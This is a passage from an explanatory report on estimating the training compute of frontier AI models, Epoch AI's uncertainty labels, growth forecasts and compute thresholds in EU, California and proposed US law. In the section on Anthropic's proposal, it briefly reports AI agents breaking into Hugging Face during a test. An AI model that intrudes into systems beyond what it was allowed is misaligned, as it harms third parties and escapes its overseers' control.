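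The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because benchmark imputation can be wrong by a factor of 5 and the hardware estimate by a factor of 2.2. Independent estimates with errors that large could easily differ by a factor of 4. A weighted combination gives 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uncertain by a factor of 2.0, with the hardware evidence getting about four-fifths of the weight.

The range for the hardware estimate doesn't account for some weaknesses in the evidence. Epoch AI based the chip count on Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, but its page *Microsoft Goodyear* (2026) lists OpenAI only as a "likely" user of the site. The page now lists a capacity of 205,000 H100-equivalents, but this includes newer B200 chips, so an analyst shouldn't use it for a run that Epoch AI thinks took place between May and September 2024. OpenAI may also have used other sites. Its chief system architect,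 Amin Tootoonchian, said that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster", as quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. If some of the clusters were outside Goodyear, OpenAI may have used more chips than Epoch AI assumed. But spreading a run over several clusters can lower utilization, because the connections between them are slower.

With the middle values for chips and days, the hardware evidence would match the listed figure only if utilization were just under 10%, less than a third of the bottom of the typical range. An error in the benchmark estimate seems more likely, because Epoch AI's test of the method included no model as large as GPT-4.5. The method also estimates how much compute other developers would have needed to get the same scores, so the result would be too low if GPT-4.5 scored poorly for the compute OpenAI used.

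According to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, improvements from the model's extra parameters were hard to see. OpenAI advertised fewer hallucinations and better emotional intelligence, both of which are difficult to test.

Other clues also point to a higher figure, though none is strong:

- OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's and 10 times as much for its output. If the number of active parameters also rose tenfold, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on only about a sixth as many tokens as GPT-4o. But *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that it used more data. Prices also reflect demand and profit margins, so this is only a rough check.
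- The same article suggests that GPT-4.5 may have taken ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, or about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It infers this from OpenAI's remark that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities", which doesn't say which model OpenAI was comparing it with.
- Interconnects estimates ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from five times the parameters and twice the data. It says that no released numbers support this. It also guesses about 600 billion active parameters, which is only about twice the leaked figure for GPT-4. With twice GPT-4's leaked token count, that gives 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
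- In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only $90 million. But this may not be separate evidence, since the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips, days and rental price already gives about $390 million.

The hardware evidence deserves more weight. Epoch AI evidently agreed when it estimated GPT-4.5's cost, saying it had better evidence about the cluster and running time than about the FLOP. Epoch AI also describes GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as comparable in scale in its list, although the listed figures differ by a factor of 7. A reasonable estimate is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a factor of 3, or about 7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶. This range is wider than the formula's factor of 2 because the chips may not have been at Goodyear and the benchmark method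 may not work at this scale.

### Three estimates from mixed evidence

Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by combining benchmark imputation with an estimate from known hardware details. Combining these methods is useful because they share few inputs, so a wrong chip count, for example, doesn't affect the benchmark estimate. The benchmark estimate may still be too low if Epoch AI used the same reference models as it did for its 2024 estimates. Those models were all at least as efficient as Llama 3, while Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced before Llama 3, in December 2023, may have been less efficient.

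Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on details of the earlier Mistral Large, information about the training cluster and benchmark scores. The Mistral Large estimate is probably too low because it relies on an advertised rental price, but combining it with other evidence reduces the error. For example, if the Mistral Large details had a third of the weight in a geometric mean and their part of the estimate was too low by a factor of 1.5, the combined figure would be too low by a factor of only 1.5^(1/3), or about 1.14.

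Epoch AI had no direct evidence of Claude Opus 4's training compute, so it reasoned from its estimates for Anthropic's Sonnet models, which were 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Sonnet 3.5 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Sonnet 4. It also thought Opus 4 could be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and estimated 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The middle of that range on a log scale is 1.0 × 10²⁶, but the list gives 1.5 × 10²⁶. The true value could be three times lower than the listed figure but only a third higher, which a reader can't tell from the single number. The comparison with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 may have pushed the figure up. If so, the estimate for Opus 4 partly depends on the unresolved estimate for GPT-4.5.

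### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI's database gives each model one of three labels, each standing for a 90% range. The table shows these ranges for a model listed at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Label | 90% range | Range for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | The developer reported the figure, or only the utilization is missing |
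| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ | Several details are missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Within a factor of about 31 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ | Epoch AI had to estimate the hardware and running time |

The factors come from steps of half an order of magnitude, since 10^0.5 is about 3.2 and 10^1.5 is about 31.6. Epoch AI adopted these definitions in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. It marks Speculative estimates with a small question mark on some of its charts.

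A label applies to the least certain of three values: training compute, parameters and dataset size. If a developer reported its compute but Epoch AI had to guess the number of parameters, Epoch AI could label the model Speculative even though the compute figure is reliable. Blank values don't count, so deleting the parameter guess could improve the label without any new evidence about compute.

The labels are also coarse. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. Read literally, the label means that GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's, to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Grok 4's. The leaked details of GPT-4's hardware and running time suggest a much narrower range. Similarly, Epoch AI's own range for Claude Opus 4 spans only a factor of 4, but a Speculative label in the database would allow a factor of almost 1,000.

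Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses the labels high-precision, low-precision and speculative, which don't match the database's labels one for one. For example, GPT-4 is low-precision in the list but Speculative in the guide to the database, so "low-precision" doesn't necessarily mean within a factor of 10. The list also uses "speculative" for models such as o1 that have no numerical estimate.

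None of these labels accounts for differences in what people count as training compute. A developer's own figure can be labeled Confident and still leave out a teacher model that took several times as much compute.

### What a usable estimate must state

To check or update an estimate, other people need the number and its label, what the analyst counted, the method, the source of each input, the range and the date. The analyst should also say what new evidence would change the estimate. The table gives these details for GPT-4.5.

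| Item | Example for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Scope | The final training run, without experiments, teacher models or the generation of synthetic data |
| Method | The hardware formula, with a smaller weight for benchmark imputation |
| Inputs and sources | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, from satellite images of Goodyear and a third party's estimate; 90 to 165 days, estimated by Epoch AI; 30–50% of the 16-bit peak, assumed from other runs; 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from Epoch AI's list |
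| Estimate and range | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a factor of 3, with 90% probability |
| Date | Evidence published up to July 2026 |
| What would change it | Proof that OpenAI trained the model elsewhere, a confirmed chip count or number format, or a statement from OpenAI comparing its compute with another model's |

The estimation method matters partly because it can make some uses of an estimate circular. Epoch AI warns that anyone studying how benchmark scores rise with compute should leave out compute figures that it imputed from benchmark scores. Its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can remove those figures.

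A copy of the database that DataHub published in March 2026 also has fields for most of the other items, including upper and lower bounds, notes on the calculation, the number format, post-training compute and the date of the last change. People who copy a compute figure into a chart or report often omit these details. They should keep at least the range, the method and the date, because without them a reader can't tell a developer's own figure from a guess based on test scores.

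## Using uncertain estimates in forecasts and regulation

An estimate that is accurate within a factor of 3 is good enough for long-run trends but not for ranking models that used similar amounts of compute. Two independent estimates of that accuracy must differ by a factor of 4.7 before an analyst can be 95% confident which model used more. Regulators set a fixed compute threshold, and a model whose estimate is close to it could be on either side.

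### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown by about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Such a rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the base-10 logarithms of the models' compute against their release dates. A slope of 0.70 a year means growth of 10^0.70, or 5x. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar trend of 4.6x a year. Growth in spending on the largest cluster accounts for a factor of about 3, and cheaper computing and longer training runs account for the remaining factor of 1.5.

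Comparing just two models gives a much less reliable rate. At 5x a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years. If the estimate for the later model is three times too low, the analyst sees only 42-fold growth, or 3.5x a year. If it is three times too high, the growth looks 375-fold, or 7.2x a year. The same error matters less over a longer period:

| Years between the two models | Later estimate 3 times too low | Later estimate 3 times too high |
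|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7x a year | 15x a year |
| 3 | 3.5x a year | 7.2x a year |
| 6 | 4.2x a year | 6.0x a year |
| 10 | 4.5x a year | 5.6x a year |

A line through many models is more reliable still, because some estimates are too high and others too low. If the models are spread evenly over the period and each estimate is accurate within a factor of k, the slope has a 90% error of about:

> log k × √12 ÷ (years × √models)

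For 30 models over six years, with each estimate accurate within a factor of 3, this comes to 0.05. If the true rate were 5x, the estimated rate would then fall between 4.5x and 5.6x. Even if each estimate were accurate only within a factor of 10, the range would be 3.9x to 6.4x.

Errors that many estimates share don't cancel out. If every estimate were double the true value, the growth rate would be unaffected, but the errors probably change over time. Developers disclosed the compute of many early models, while analysts infer that of many recent ones from benchmark scores, which usually overestimates it. If all the estimates from the last two years of a six-year series were double the true values, a true growth rate of 5x per year would appear as 5.8x, and adding more models wouldn't correct this. The interval from the fit doesn't account for this error because it reflects only how widely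 the models scatter around the trend line.

Missing estimates can instead make the growth rate look too low, if the largest recent training runs are the ones left out of the trend line. Epoch AI counted 70 notable models from 2023, and only 44 had a known compute figure. It argues that including the others would change its forecasts little, because the two groups lead to similar projections for 2030, at 155 and 140 models a year. But that comparison covers the number of models, not their size. Some of the largest models now lack estimates, so the gaps could affect the growth rate more than the model count.

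Errors in compute estimates have a fairly small effect on forecasts of when compute will reach some level. If compute grows 5x a year, it triples in about eight months, so an estimate that is off by a factor of three shifts the forecast date by about eight months.

### The missing estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP dates from mid-2025, so it contains no 2026 models. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, remains the largest known run, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the leading closed models of 2026, outsiders have little more than individual guesses and a statement from Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, guessed 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, while Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

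If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing by 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is a fifth of that. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

The available estimates are too uncertain to show how fast training compute is growing. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos is double the figure for Grok 4, and the models are nine months apart, which implies growth of 2.5x a year. If his guess is off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the annual rate could be anywhere from 0.6x, a decline, to 11x.

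### The chance that a model is above a threshold

Regulators have set thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. An estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ is below the lower one, but the true figure may not be. To find the chance that it is above, an analyst first calculates how far the estimate is from the threshold, in standard deviations:

> (log estimate − log threshold) × 1.645 ÷ log k

The 1.645 is used because a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the middle. For an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP within a factor of 3, the result is −0.33, which under a normal distribution (the bell curve) means a 37% chance that the training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives the chance for other estimates.

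| Estimate (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵, if within a factor of 3 | If within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 4% | 19% |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 15% | 31% |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 37% | 44% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 85% | 69% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 99% | 87% |

As an estimate of training compute becomes less certain, the probability that the model exceeds the threshold moves closer to 50%. A vague estimate below the threshold is therefore weaker evidence that the model falls below it than a precise estimate of the same value.

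Whether GPT-4.5's estimated training compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP depends on the method, since the figure on Epoch AI's list is below that level and the hardware estimate is well above it. The combined estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of 3, gives about an 85% chance that the true figure exceeded 10²⁶.

Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify because the middle of Epoch AI's range for its training compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, so the true figure is about as likely to be above that level as below it.

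### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but might be above it. It searched thoroughly only among seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. For other developers, it mainly looked for high scores on benchmarks and leaderboards. The count covers only models that their developers have made public.

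Both numbers are less certain than they appear. Of the 25 models on the list with a specific figure, six are estimated at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, including Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵. Even if that estimate were accurate within a factor of 3, Mistral Large would have only a 56% chance of exceeding the threshold.

Adding up every model's probability of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP gives a better total than counting the estimates above that threshold. Ten models estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP within a factor of 10 would add nothing to a simple count, but about four of them would probably exceed the threshold. Epoch AI gives no probabilities for its 22 uncertain models. If each had a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold, they would add six or seven to the total.

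The numbers should rise quickly as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. For models above 10²⁶, Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest run from spending, hardware prices and running time. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, and draws simulated models from that distribution. The results depend heavily on how much developers invest:

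| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast for the start of 2027 is almost due, and outsiders can't tell which scenario came closest. Anthropic's statement is evidence against the aggressive scenario, since Anthropic is one of the few companies that could have contributed many such models. But the statement was about released models, while Epoch AI counts each training run once, however many products a developer builds on it.

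A threshold that rose with the largest training run would keep the number of models it covers manageable. In the median scenario, only 11 of the new models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. But regulators would need to know how much compute the largest run used, which is the figure developers are least willing to publish.

### What the EU and California attach to the thresholds

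The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

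California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, according to 机器之心. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

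Under both the EU and California laws, developers calculate their own training compute, following rules such as the Commission's. An outsider's estimate therefore doesn't determine whether a model is covered, but it can help a regulator decide which companies to question. A regulator has ample reason to question a developer whose model has a 37% chance of exceeding the threshold, but would need stronger evidence to justify a fine.

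These laws could also help analysts. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Inclusion would usually suggest that a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the Commission can add models trained with less, and the list wouldn't give the exact figure.

### Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US federal law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's. The law would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

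| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Size of the company | No minimum | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
| Who receives reports | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | A federal agency |

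Covered developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who disclosed the company's compute limit, now argues that the threshold misses some highly capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation. Outsiders can't check whether the models involved were below the threshold.

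Anthropic later turned the proposal into a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the threshold, saying the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

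Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer a very high threshold. That much compute costs about $21 million at $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price is likely to keep falling. But if the bill still includes the financial test from the June proposal, it would cover a startup only if the company also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

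The financial test would also make the law less dependent on exact compute figures. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 2% of that. Most companies with such budgets that train large models would exceed the threshold by a wide margin, so a threefold error in a compute estimate would rarely matter.

But the proposal probably wouldn't make the figures public, because Anthropic wants to forbid evaluators from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

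### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. Epoch AI notes that developers roughly know a model's compute before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and it can be compared across companies. A regulator can therefore impose duties before anyone has tested the model. Epoch AI also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute. On this view, the threshold only has to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and regulators can then use other tests to assess how dangerous they are.

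The main argument against compute thresholds is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. The version of OpenAI's o1 that reasons longest scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks this improvement took less than 10% more training compute, assuming OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Spending more time reasoning when answering also contributed to the higher scores. If GPT-4o had been just below a threshold, o1 might have been below it too. Tools also add capability without more training. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to a programmer's files and software.

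Epoch AI doubts that periodically lowering the compute threshold will be enough, because nobody knows how much capability a given amount of reinforcement learning, distillation or synthetic data adds, or how these methods affect one another. Lowering the threshold could work if more efficient pretraining were the only change. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with direct tests of models, or regulating companies and uses of AI instead of individual models.

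According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. That supports looking at a company's total compute as well as its largest run.

Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence against a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP than against compute thresholds in general. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more of Anthropic's models, but it would also cover GPT-4, a 2023 model far behind current systems. As methods improve, any fixed threshold misses capable new models that need little compute while still covering weak old ones that used a lot.

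Other measures have weaknesses too. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's objection that a developer could make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, at almost no commercial cost because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on broad capability tests would mean either selling a worse product or cheating, and an auditor would be more likely to notice. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, safety tests and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

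International agreements depend even more on the amount of compute that a dangerous model requires. Some proposals would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train one. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. If a dangerous model requires a third of that compute, inspectors have to look for clusters of about 11,000 H100s, which are easier to hide.

backslashN fears that Anthropic's figures are bad news for such agreements, because unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, he reasons, matching it would still take 10²⁶, and matching its successors would take more.

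### Circular uses of imputed estimates

Researchers studying how benchmark scores rise with compute have to leave out compute figures imputed from those scores. Suppose a curve fitted to open models shows scores of 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 62% at 10²⁵, a rise of 12 points for every tenfold increase. A closed model scores 74%, so an analyst uses the curve to impute 10²⁶ FLOP. If a researcher adds this model to the chart, it will fit the curve perfectly. It would fit just as well if the developer had used only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a method four times as efficient, because the analystworked out the compute figure from the score alone.

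Imputed figures also make the result look more certain than it is. If a researcher adds 20 imputed models to 20 with known compute, and the imputed ones have a similar spread and fall exactly on the fitted line, the standard error of the slope drops by about half, even though the new points add no evidence about the slope. In practice, Epoch AI takes the median over several benchmarks, so a model won't sit exactly on every curve, but the problem is the same.

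Studies of algorithmic efficiency, the performance a method gets from a given amount of compute, have a related problem. The usual measure compares two models with the same score:

> efficiency gain = compute of the older model ÷ compute of the newer model

If the older model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the newer one 10²⁵, the efficiency gain is a factor of 3. But if both are estimates within a factor of 3, the true gain could be anything from 0.6, a loss, to 14. If the analyst imputed the newer model's compute from a curve based on older models, they will find no gain, because that method relies on the assumption that training methods haven't improved.

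Overestimating a model's training compute makes progress in methods look smaller than it is. Nesov cut his guess for Claude Opus 4.x's training compute to a quarter of the original figure. The model's abilities hadn't changed, so anyone who had relied on the first guess would have underestimated Anthropic's efficiency by a factor of 4.

### Forecasts that depend on a published estimate

Forecasting questions about training compute usually rely on someone's estimate to decide the answer. In March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to predict how many notable models in 2027 would use more than 10% of the compute of the largest training run. The answer depends on the compute estimates for the largest run and all the others.

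Applying the same rule to the 2025 models on Epoch AI's list shows how much a single revision can matter. The largest is Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table's other two figures are plausible alternative estimates for Grok-3, one based on Elon Musk's comparison with Grok-2 and the other on the longest and most efficient run that the evidence allows.

| Estimate for Grok-3 (FLOP) | Compute needed to count | 2025 models that count, including Grok-3 |
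|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| 7.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 2 |

Changing one estimate moves the number of models above the threshold from two to six, even though the other models are unchanged. A new model can also change the count. When Grok 4 became the largest run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the 10% threshold rose to 5 × 10²⁵. Claude Sonnet 4 is listed at exactly that figure, so it no longer counts as "more than 10%". One of the models still above the threshold, Llama 4 Behemoth, was in training when Epoch AI listed it.

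Missing estimates matter at least as much. The list includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without compute estimates, so they can't count towards the answer, however much compute their training used.

A forecaster asked whether a database will show a model above 10²⁷ FLOP by a certain date has to predict both the training run and the publication of an estimate. If there is an 80% chance that such a model exists and, if it does, a 40% chance that the database will show it above the threshold in time, the chance of a "yes" is 32%. Anyone who read that as the probability that the model exists would badly underestimate it.

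Careful wording can prevent some disputes over a forecasting question. The question should name the database and the date for checking it, so that later revisions don't reopen the result. It should also say whether a range or a "probably above" judgement is enough to resolve it. If the database has no estimate for the models most likely to qualify, cancelling the question is fairer than answering "no", because a blank entry isn't evidence of a small training run.
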